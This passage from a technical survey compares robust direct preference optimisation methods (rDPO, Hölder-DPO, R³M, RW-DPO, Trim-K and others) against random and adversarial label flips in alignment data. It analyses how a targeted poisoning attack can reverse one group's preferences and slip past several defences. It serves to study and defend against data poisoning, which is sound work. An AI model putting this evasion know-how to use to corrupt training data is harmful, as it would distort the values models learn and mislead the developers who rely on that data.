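Both losses have a simpler form, because ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z. The cDPO loss is ℓ(z) + cz, and the rDPO loss is ℓ(z) − cz/(1 − 2c). So cDPO penalises confident agreement with the labels, while rDPO rewards it. For a single pair of responses, let q be the share of recorded labels that favour the better one. Setting the gradient to zero gives these fitted win rates:

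- cDPO: 1/2 + (1 − 2c)(q − 1/2)
- rDPO: 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/(1 − 2c)

Suppose honest annotators prefer the better response 70% of the time and 20% of labels flip at random. Then q is 62%. With c = 20%, rDPO recovers the 70%. Ordinary DPO fits 62%, and cDPO fits 57% because it shrinks the preference toward 50% a second time. Neither correction can move a win rate across 50%, so neither can correct a ranking that false labels have reversed.

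The developer rarely knows the flip rate. If the true rate is f and the assumed rate is c, rDPO multiplies the true win rate's distance from one half by (1 − 2f)/(1 − 2c). A value of c that is too low leaves preferences partly shrunk towards one half, and one that is too high exaggerates them. Once c reaches the share of labels favouring the less popular response, the fitted reward difference is infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. At c = 20%, rDPO would push the reward difference towards infinity for every clean pair with at least 80% agreement. Reward-model data usually contain only one label per pair, so a model flexible enough to fit each comparison separately could lower the rDPO loss without limit for any c above zero.

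When the noise rate varies between comparisons, each comparison needs its own estimate. *DrEM* (2026) uses such estimates in a noise-corrected loss for video recommendation, and proves that the correction improves as the estimates approach the true rates.

Even with the right flip rate c, the correction makes the fit more sensitive to chance. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2c)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs on clean data, or 2.8 times as many at c = 20% and 25 times at 40%. Their guarantee also covers only random flips, which Zhou and colleagues call a strictly weaker form of corruption than the adaptive corruption they study.

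Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO, which uses label smoothing, reached 0.83. When they instead fitted separate reward models and trained the language model against them, the mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing, 0.94 with the noise correction and 0.99 with clean labels. Label smoothing therefore helped the reward model although it hurt DPO.

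### Giving less weight to labels that fit badly

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO) needs no flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average loss with

−β′ log(average of s^(1/β′)).

The gradient then multiplies each label's usual contribution by s^(1/β′), divided by the average of s^(1/β′) over the dataset. A smaller β′ discounts badly fitting labels more sharply. For example, if a dataset has two labels and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 37%, their weights at β′ = 0.1 are about 2 and 0. The default is β′ = 1.

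The name Dr. DPO is misleading, because distributionally robust training usually minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data, which emphasises the comparisons that fit worst, while Dr. DPO uses the most favourable reweighting. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has the more usual aim of performing well for a population whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Emphasising badly fitting comparisons could help with that, but it would also give false labels more weight.

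Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, minimises the average of

−(1 + k) s^k + k s^(1+k).

The exponent k (γ in the paper) is 2 by default. At k = 1 the loss is the squared loss that SquareχPO uses, (1 − s)², minus a constant. At k = 2 the loss is also bounded, running from 0 when the model gives the recorded choice probability 0 to −1 when it gives that choice probability 1.

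An older method for mislabelled binary data, γ-logistic regression, also discounts labels that fit badly. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, maximise the average of

[s / (s^(k+1) + (1 − s)^(k+1))^(1/(k+1))]^k.

They show that for large k the method recovers the true weights even when the flip rate varies with the features, as long as both answers are equally likely to flip. An adversary who favours one side violates that condition.

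*PORT* (2026) reweights individual tokens instead of whole comparisons, with weights chosen to reduce the bias that noisy labels cause in the gradient.

### The influence of a false label

An estimator's influence function measures how fast the estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of contamination enters the data. For these losses it equals −H⁻¹ times the average gradient on the contaminating labels, where H is the average curvature on clean data. H does not depend on the false labels, so their influence can vanish only if their average gradient vanishes. Up to sign, the gradient on each label is the feature difference v times a weight. The table gives these weights, computed from the formulas with c = 10%.

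| Loss | Weight on a label | s = 90% | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 1% | Limit as s → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − s | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| cDPO | 1 − s − c | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 1 − s + c/(1 − 2c) | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before dividing by the dataset average | s(1 − s) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, k = 2 | 6s²(1 − s)² | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0 |

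A false label on a clear pair has a small s. Under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, its weight rises towards a positive constant as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. Under Hölder-DPO the weight falls to zero, so the loss is redescending. In their theorem, Fujisawa and colleagues derive a slightly different weight, s^k(1 − s), because they treat the second term of the loss as independent of the labels. The practical loss estimates that term from the recorded labels, which adds another factor of 1 − s, but both weights fall to zero as s does.

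Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, but Dr. DPO is. Their proof divides a flipped label's weight by the average over flipped labels only. Both quantities shrink together, so the resulting weight still averages 1. The actual loss divides by the average over all comparisons, which stays well above zero as long as most labels fit. The weight of a strongly contradicted label therefore vanishes.

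Redescending losses give little weight to any label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction, whether the label is honest or false. If the model is confidently wrong, the honest labels that could correct it have almost no effect, and the result of training can depend on the initial parameters.

### The tail assumption

The influence function describes the effect of tiny amounts of contamination. To cover larger amounts, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the average of s^k over flipped labels is approximately zero when the weights are close to the true ones. This means the true model must assign the flipped labels a probability near zero.

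This assumption holds for clear comparisons but not for typical ones. If 99% of honest annotators prefer the better response, a label for the worse one has s = 0.01 and s² = 0.0001. If only 70% do, it has s = 0.3 and s² = 0.09, about a fifth of the 0.49 for a label favouring the better response. The assumption is also local, in that it implies false labels barely move a model already near the truth but does not imply that training will get the model there.

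Under this assumption, the fitted model also provides an estimate of the contamination rate without any trusted labels:

1. Train with the Hölder-DPO loss and calculate s for every recorded label.
2. Estimate the clean share as average(s) × average(s^k)/average(s^(1+k)). The estimated contamination rate is 1 minus this share.
3. Flag that fraction of the comparisons as mislabelled, starting with the lowest s.

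If s is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every false one, the ratio in step 2 equals 1 and average(s) equals the clean share. But the formula cannot distinguish contamination from honest disagreement. On clean data where every pair has p = 0.7, it gives a contamination rate of 14% if the model predicts 70% and 30% if the model is certain of the better response.

### Results on language models

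Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy throughout, but it had most of that lead before the researchers flipped any labels. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 7.3 for rDPO and 8.4 for DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to noise already in the dataset. When they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40%. False labels should not improve a model, so the win rate probably reflects something besides robustness.

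Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with flip rates from 10% to 40%, comparing Hölder-DPO with DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every rate. Its contamination estimates were accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that. The next table shows how the exponent affected the results at a 40% flip rate. The last column is derived from the two before it.

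| k | Average reward | Estimated contamination | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default exponent missed nearly half of the flips. An exponent of 6 gave a better estimate, but a developer who does not know the true rate could not tell that it was better.

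They next used Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF with 42,500 training comparisons in which answers from GPT-4 replace low-quality preferred responses. Hölder-DPO detected flips almost perfectly and had the highest win rate with two small base models. On OASST1, a multilingual dataset of 18,000 messages, they flipped 40% of the labels and trained two larger models:

| Loss | Win rate, Ministral 8B | Win rate, NeMo 12B |
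|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The first two datasets suit the tail assumption unusually well. In the film-review data, a classifier determined every clean label and the researchers discarded close pairs, so there was no honest disagreement. In Golden HH, many pairs compare a GPT-4 answer with a much weaker one. All these experiments flipped labels at random across the whole dataset, so none tested an attack on one group.

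### Cleaning HH-RLHF

Fujisawa and colleagues also applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH-RLHF data, whose true contamination rate is unknown. With Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method estimated a rate of about 25%. Removing the flagged comparisons and retraining improved the win rate for each of several losses. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

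The improvement suggests that the removed comparisons were unhelpful for training, but not that a quarter of the labels were false. If p = 0.75, which is roughly what annotator agreement on this dataset implies, even clean data would produce an estimate of 25% from a model that is certain and 15% from a model that predicts 75%.

The paper prints two of the removed comparisons. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine, and in the other, a user asks where to hide a camera in someone's belongings. In each comparison, both responses give some help, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these as flipped labels because the other response is more helpful. But part of HH-RLHF records which response is less harmful, and by that standard the annotators may have been right. A higher average win rate would not reveal damage limited to such prompts.

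### The losses on the running example

The calculations in this subsection follow from the published losses and do not appear in the papers. In the running example, the attack leaves the targeted group with 1,500 labels for the better response and 3,500 for the worse one. The calculations use the global contamination rate of 2% for c and the defaults for the other parameters. The table gives the fitted win rate of the better response, assuming unlimited training.

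| Loss | Targeted group, separate weights | Other groups, separate weights | Everyone, one shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or ordinary reward model | 30% | 70% | 68% |
| cDPO | 31% | 69% | 67% |
| rDPO | 29% | 71% | 69% |
| γ-logistic regression | 30% | 70% | 68% |
| Dr. DPO | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hölder-DPO | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The noise correction moves every win rate further from 50%, which for this group is slightly the wrong way. Setting c to the local flip rate of 40% would be worse, because that correction is right for random flips and this adversary flipped only labels that favoured the better response. The corrected win rate would be (0.3 − 0.4)/0.2 = −50%, which no model can fit, so training would push the reward difference towards minus infinity.

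When 70% of a pair's labels favor one response, the default redescending losses push that response's fitted win rate toward 1. For a pair with recorded win rate q and fitted win rate s, the Hölder-DPO gradient at k = 2 is proportional to (2q − 1)s²(1 − s)². Its direction depends only on which response has more labels, so the fit never settles at an intermediate win rate. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 behaves the same way. The denominator in γ-logistic regression accounts for both possible labels, and the fit settles at the recorded win rate. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation of the corresponding term is coarse.

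With separate weights, the honest labels in the targeted group become the outliers. Hölder-DPO would estimate 30% contamination and flag 30,000 honest comparisons, including all 1,500 of the group's remaining votes for the better response. It would miss all 2,000 false labels. With one shared weight, it would flag all 2,000 false labels, but also 30,000 honest comparisons.

Shared parameters can therefore prevent the reversal if the other groups' comparisons make the model confident about the targeted group too. When the model gives the group's better response a 50% chance of being preferred, the total downward pull of the group's labels on that prediction is 1,000 under the logistic loss and 750 under Hölder-DPO. At a prediction of 90%, the figures are 3,000 and 97. As the prediction moves away from the group's labels, their pull grows under the logistic loss but nearly disappears under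 Hölder-DPO, whose loss is redescending.

In the design with a shared weight and a penalised offset, the logistic loss with a penalty of 500b² gave the targeted group a fitted win rate of 48%. With the same penalty, Hölder-DPO keeps the group's preference correct. Fitting the group's false majority could lower the total loss by at most 2,000, while the 95,000 clean comparisons push the shared weight steadily upwards. Once that weight exceeds 2, an offset large enough to reverse the group adds a penalty of more than 2,000. Without a penalty on the offset, the model that reverses the group again has the lowest loss, although training may stop before reaching it.

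Like any shared weight, this design would also override a group whose honest annotators preferred the other response. Fujisawa and colleagues accept this limitation because their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and deviations from it as noise. They recommend other methods when minority views matter.

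## Trimming and explicit outlier terms

A robust loss applies the same formula to every comparison. Other methods handle each comparison separately, either by giving it an extra parameter that can account for a wrong label or by deleting or downweighting it. Most of them do this based on how poorly the label fits the model. Trim-K does not use the labels, only how far flipping one could move the model's weights.

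### R³M: an offset for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an unknown offset δ to each comparison. Let z again be the fitted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Their method, R³M, gives the recorded choice the probability σ(z + δ), so a large offset lets the model accept a label without changing any rewards. A penalty of λ|δ| per comparison, with λ between 0 and 1, keeps most offsets at exactly zero. Training alternates between two steps:

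1. Hold the reward model fixed and set each offset to max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).
2. Hold the offsets fixed and take a gradient step on the reward model.

The first step raises the probability of any badly fitting label to 1 − λ and leaves the other labels unchanged. A label's weight in the gradient is one minus its probability, so R³M is equivalent to ordinary training with that weight capped at λ. With λ = 0.5, a label to which the reward model alone assigns a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.99. The weight of a badly fitting label never falls to zero, so the loss is not redescending.

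The main theorem covers a finite set of prompts and responses in which each prompt-response pair has its own reward. If s of the n comparisons have a non-zero true offset, the data-weighted squared error is at most a constant times s/n plus the usual sampling error. The contamination term vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n, so it does not vanish when an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the labels. If s is no larger than the number of rewards to be estimated, the error shrinks at the same rate as on clean data.

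This theorem does not show that the offsets help, so the evidence for R³M comes from its experiments. The theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the first step, and at that value the formula sets every offset to zero, so the result is a bound for ordinary maximum likelihood. Its contamination term is of order √ε before squaring, the same as in the bound Zhou and colleagues proved for that method.

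Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots from comparisons labelled by the true reward, with three kinds of labelling error. R³M had a higher average score than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 conditions. The kind of error closest to an attack flips the clearest comparisons in each batch. The table shows the robot's performance as a share of what it achieves when trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

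| Clearest labels flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R³M | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

At 25%, neither method produces a usable robot, and the differences between them are smaller than the spread between runs.

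They also added the offsets to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets without flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 64.1% with the offsets and 59.9% with plain DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 62.1% and 57.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A simpler alternative trains DPO once, drops the comparisons that fit badly and trains again. It did slightly better than the offsets on summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on HH-RLHF (55.1%).

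R³M gave a non-zero offset to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, which Bukharin and colleagues read as a sign of how noisy each dataset is. Hölder-DPO estimated 25% contamination for HH-RLHF. The 1.2% and 25% figures differ so much partly because λ controls how many of R³M's offsets are non-zero, so neither is a count of wrong labels.

### Reliability weights

An offset can excuse a false label but cannot reverse it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 that can. If the model's probability for the recorded choice is s, RW-DPO uses

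w s + (1 − w)(1 − s).

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on the opposite label. The steps are:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, so that the model has an opinion about each comparison.
2. Divide every z by a robust estimate of the spread of all the z values.
3. Keep w = 1 where the model agrees with the label or contradicts it by less than a cut-off c. Lower w elsewhere, using a closed formula.
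4. Train DPO with these weights, then return to step 2.

The formula in step 3 comes from a penalty on −log w that stops growing once w is small, so completely reversing a label incurs a finite penalty. A second setting determines whether any label is completely reversed. With the values Luo and colleagues used for language models, no weight falls below 0.54, so the method removes almost all the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses them.

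They also prove a limit on detecting flips. If the true reward difference d is known and a label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best possible guess from that label about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 30% for a pair with p = 0.7. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires reward differences of about log n. For 100,000 comparisons that is 11.5, which corresponds to annotators agreeing 99.999% of the time.

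For a linear reward, a further theorem shows that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true weights even when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped, a case R³M's theorem does not cover. But it assumes that honest annotators become almost unanimous as the dataset grows and that the initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to their language-model settings.

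Their simulations compare the three approaches. In one, the chance that a comparison was flipped depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, which partly concentrates the contamination. The table shows the angle between the fitted and true weights, converted to degrees. Training on the true labels gave an angle of 8.8°.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary fit | Trimmed likelihood | ℓ1 offsets | RW-DPO |
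|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 14.2° | 14.8° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 22.1° | 23.1° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 36.4° | 36.4° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 59.4° | 58.6° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO was the best of the three at contamination levels up to 30%, but it removed only a small part of the error, and at 40% no method helped. The researchers also tuned all the methods on true labels for a fifth of the comparisons, an advantage few developers have.

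The methods differ more in which labels they flag. When only very clear comparisons were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. The ℓ1 offsets flagged 99% of the flips, but also 35% of the correct labels.

Luo and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. They measured accuracy on clean test comparisons.

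| Labels flipped | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

RW-DPO's win rate appears unaffected by flipped labels, but its accuracy was lower than DPO's in every row and dropped more as flips increased. Someone who wants good text may prefer win rate, but accuracy is closer to measuring whether the method recovers the reward. The weights also detected flipped labels poorly here, flagging about 30% of them and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 10%, only a quarter of the flagged labels were wrong.

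### Trim-K: deleting what could do the most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* scores each comparison by β‖v‖, the length of the fixed gradient shift that a flip causes in a linear model. A flip reverses the feature difference v without changing its length, so the defender can calculate these flip-impact scores from contaminated data without detecting which labels were flipped.

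Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is an upper bound on the number of flips, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those K comparisons but weights the one ranked r among them by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). This is close to deleting them when τ is small and close to ordinary DPO when τ is large.

The analysis compares the gradient that the defended learner follows with the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. The difference has two parts. The clean bias is the change that trimming would cause even if every label were correct, and the surviving attack is the effect of flips among the comparisons that remain. Write a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … for the sorted scores of the N comparisons. Then

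- the clean bias is at most (K a_{K+1} + a₁ + … + a_K)/N, and
- the surviving attack is at most K a_{K+1}/(N − K).

Let Δ be the sum of the two, and let μ be the lower bound on the loss's curvature given earlier, computed for the retained comparisons. If both training runs remain in a bounded region, the weights stay within Δ/μ of those from clean training, however long training lasts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, is at most ½(Δ/μ)².

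These formulas do not show that trimming helps. Without a defence, K flips shift the gradient by at most (a₁ + … + a_K)/N, and the limit on the clean bias from trimming already includes that whole expression. If all feature differences have the same length and K is 30% of the data, the limit on the gradient shift is 0.30 times the common score without trimming and 1.03 times with it. Trimming can improve the guarantee only where the clean bias is much smaller than its limit, which happens when the deleted comparisons would have affected the model in much the same way as the rest. The paper notes that its bounds do not rank the methods.

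### Flipping 30% of the Stanford Human Preferences labels

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a linear model on 384 features from a frozen text-embedding network. The attacks flipped 48,000 labels, and the defender knew this number. The top-impact attack flipped the comparisons with the highest scores. The targeted attack, from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, chose flips whose combined gradient shifts push the model away from what it would learn through clean training. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy over 100 candidate responses per prompt. "Regularised" means the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

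| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
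| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K achieved its best result, a drop from 0.155 to 0.018, against an attack that flipped exactly the 48,000 comparisons it deletes. Trimming therefore removed every false label, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data.

Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It deleted only 20,232 of the false labels, or 42%, along with 27,768 honest comparisons, which lowered the contamination rate only from 30% to 24.8%. With regularisation, Trim-K reached a divergence of 0.1176 and Soft-Trim-K 0.1232, compared with 0.1296 for regularisation alone. Most of the improvement over DPO thus came from the regularisation penalty. The scores also contributed, since deleting the same number of comparisons at random gave a divergence 0.009 higher than regularised Trim-K.

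The robust losses built for random noise did far worse than plain DPO under both attacks. WDPO and KLDPO, which were designed for population shifts, did best under the targeted attack, at 0.103 and 0.107. But they scored about the same in every condition, including 0.096 and 0.089 with no attack, so they miss much of what a model could learn from clean data.

At realistic contamination rates, regularisation can do more harm than the attack. In smaller experiments on three datasets, plain DPO stayed closer to the clean policy than any regularised method under a targeted attack on 5% of the labels. On HH-RLHF, the divergence from the clean policy, measured over two responses per prompt, was 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.039 with regularisation. The regularised methods beat plain DPO on all three datasets only once the attack reached 20% of the labels.

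### Choosing the budget K

The guarantee applies only if K is at least the true number of flips, but setting K higher than that makes the defender lose clean data without any benefit. With a budget of 48,000 and no attack, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

A second experiment kept a targeted attack on 20% of the labels fixed and varied K. Without regularisation, deleting more comparisons generally made the result worse, even as K approached the true number of corrupted labels. On HH-RLHF, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when K was 32% of the data. When the researchers chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender does not have, the best K for unregularised Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs. With regularisation, K made little difference.

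### When the flips fall in one group

An adversary can calculate flip-impact scores too, and can avoid comparisons with unusually long feature differences. In the running example, 2,000 false labels have reversed the majority in a group of 5,000 comparisons, leaving 1,500 votes for the better response and 3,500 for the worse one. If the 2,000 longest feature differences in the dataset lie outside the group, Trim-K deletes none of the false labels. If they lie inside the group, and length is unrelated to which labels are false, Trim-K deletes 2,000 of the group's comparisons, about 800 of them false. This leaves 900 votes for the better response and 2,100 for the worse one, so the fitted win rate is still 30%.

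Length also doesn't account for how many comparisons there are in each direction. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons of feature A and 100 of feature B, every comparison has the same score, although flipping a comparison of B moves B's weight about 100 times as far as flipping a comparison of A moves A's. A score that included the inverse Hessian would rank B's comparisons first, but with K = 100 the defender would then delete all the data about B.

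Methods that evaluate labels by their fit have the opposite problem, because the honest labels fit worst in a reversed group. Trimmed maximum likelihood searches for the deletion that leaves the lowest loss. Suppose it is allowed to delete 2,000 comparisons and the group has its own weight. The table gives the total loss on the remaining comparisons after refitting.

| Comparisons deleted | Votes left in the group, better to worse | Total loss |
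|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 false labels | 1,500 to 1,500 | 60,100 |
| 2,000 minority votes outside the group | 1,500 to 3,500 | 58,600 |
| The group's 1,500 votes for the better response, and 500 minority votes outside | 0 to 3,500 | 57,400 |

The correct deletion has the highest loss of the three. The lowest loss comes from removing every remaining vote for the better response, which completes the attack. A practical algorithm may stop before it reaches that solution, but minimizing the loss does not push it towards the correct one.

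The first row also shows a limit of deletion. Even a learner that identified and removed every false label would be left with a tie, because the adversary changed only votes for the better response. Perfect deletion raises the threshold for a tie from ρ = p − 1/2 to ρ = 2p − 1, which is 40% here. To recover the original split of 3,500 to 1,500, the learner would have to reverse the false labels rather than delete them.

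RW-DPO can reverse labels, but it starts from an ordinary DPO fit. If that fit has already learned the reversed preference, the labels that disagree with it are the uncorrupted ones. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which an adversary flips exactly the comparisons on which the true weights and some other set of weights disagree. DPO then learns the other weights, and RW-DPO stays near them.

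Offsets can be sparse across the whole dataset but common within one group. In the running example, R³M needs them on 2% of all 100,000 comparisons but on 40% of the group's 5,000. A reward model with 4,096 features has more parameters than there are false labels (2,000), so the contamination counts as sparse by the standard of Bukharin and colleagues, and the average error shrinks as fast as on clean data. The model still reverses the group's preference, because the average error over all comparisons can be small even when the error on the group's comparisons is large.

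R³M also assigns offsets to the wrong labels. With separate weights and λ = 0.5, it gives offsets to 30,000 honest minority votes, including all 1,500 of the group's votes for the better response, and to none of the false labels. The group's fitted win rate is 21%, compared with 30% for the ordinary loss. If λ is above 0.7, no label in the example receives an offset and the two fits are identical.

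Shared parameters can help here, as they can with redescending losses. In the design with a shared weight and a penalised offset for the whole group, R³M with λ = 0.5 raises the group's fitted win rate from 48% to 54%, just enough to get the order right. This happens because the cap reduces the influence of the group's false majority, while the clean comparisons elsewhere keep the shared weight high.

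## Defences that use annotators, trusted labels or group membership

The proof that no estimator can beat the group thresholds assumes that the learner has only the comparisons and their labels. Developers usually also know which annotator gave each label, and often know the topic or language of each prompt. They can also pay people they trust to judge some comparisons again.

### Annotators who mislead everywhere

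*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) studies voters whose identities the learner does not know. A share 1 − ε of the votes follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the rest come from a population with reversed odds, in which the weaker item wins as often as the stronger one should. Because the votes are anonymous, this is the same as random flips at rate ε. If the learner knows ε, it can correct the observed win rates as rDPO does and then rank the items.

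Finding the best K of n items then takes a number of comparisons proportional to

n log n / ((1 − 2ε)² Δ²),

where Δ is the gap in strength between the last item in the top K and the next one, divided by the largest strength. No method can need fewer, up to a constant. If ε is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate it first, and the proven requirement rises to n log² n / ((1 − 2ε)⁴ Δ⁴). At ε = 40%, the factor that depends on ε is 25 in the first case and 625 in the second. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase is an open question.

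If the dishonest voters answer at random instead of reversing the odds, the factor at 40% is only 2.8. Anonymous adversaries therefore do more harm than anonymous voters who answer at random. Knowing who cast each vote can make adversaries the less harmful group, because a learner can reverse the answers of anyone it identifies as consistently wrong.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, build this into the Bradley–Terry model by giving each annotator a competence t between −1 and 1:

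P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(t · (r(A) − r(B))).

An honest annotator has t = 1, someone who clicks at random has t = 0, and someone who reverses the odds has t = −1. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, estimates rewards and competences together:

1. Give each comparison a weight κ, which is 1/4 if the current fit considers the outcome a coin toss and smaller if the fit is more certain.
2. Hold the rewards fixed. For each comparison an annotator made, let d be the fitted reward of the chosen item minus that of the other one. Set the annotator's competence to Σd / (2Σκd²).
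3. Hold the competences fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle, then return to step 1.

Annotators who mostly choose items with lower fitted rewards get a negative competence, and step 3 then counts their votes in reverse.

The convergence theorem shows that each round raises the likelihood and that the algorithm approaches a point where the likelihood is flat. This point need not be the maximum, and the theorem does not guarantee recovery of the true rewards. The theorem also requires rewards to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which means the best item beats the worst at most 55% of the time. A supporting lemma requires at least on the order of one comparison for every combination of annotator and item. That would be 37 million comparisons for the larger of the two real datasets that Shejole and colleagues tested, which has 250,249.

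In that dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The small difference is unsurprising because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with obvious answers. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers until they made up 44.4% of all annotators. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. BoRaEM and two related methods that estimate annotator competence stayed the most accurate, while methods that do not estimate it lost much of their accuracy.

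BoRaEM gives each item its own reward, so it needs items that appear in many comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces these separate rewards with a neural network trained on all annotators' comparisons. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns one signed trust value per annotator together with the network, and no two annotators have to judge the same pair.

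TriTrust was tested on simulated robots with four artificial annotators, one of whom reversed the odds. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, a robot arm trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and the standard method's success rate stayed near zero. In another task with five annotators and 500 comparisons, replacing a random annotator with an adversarial one raised the average score from 263 to 533, but this advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

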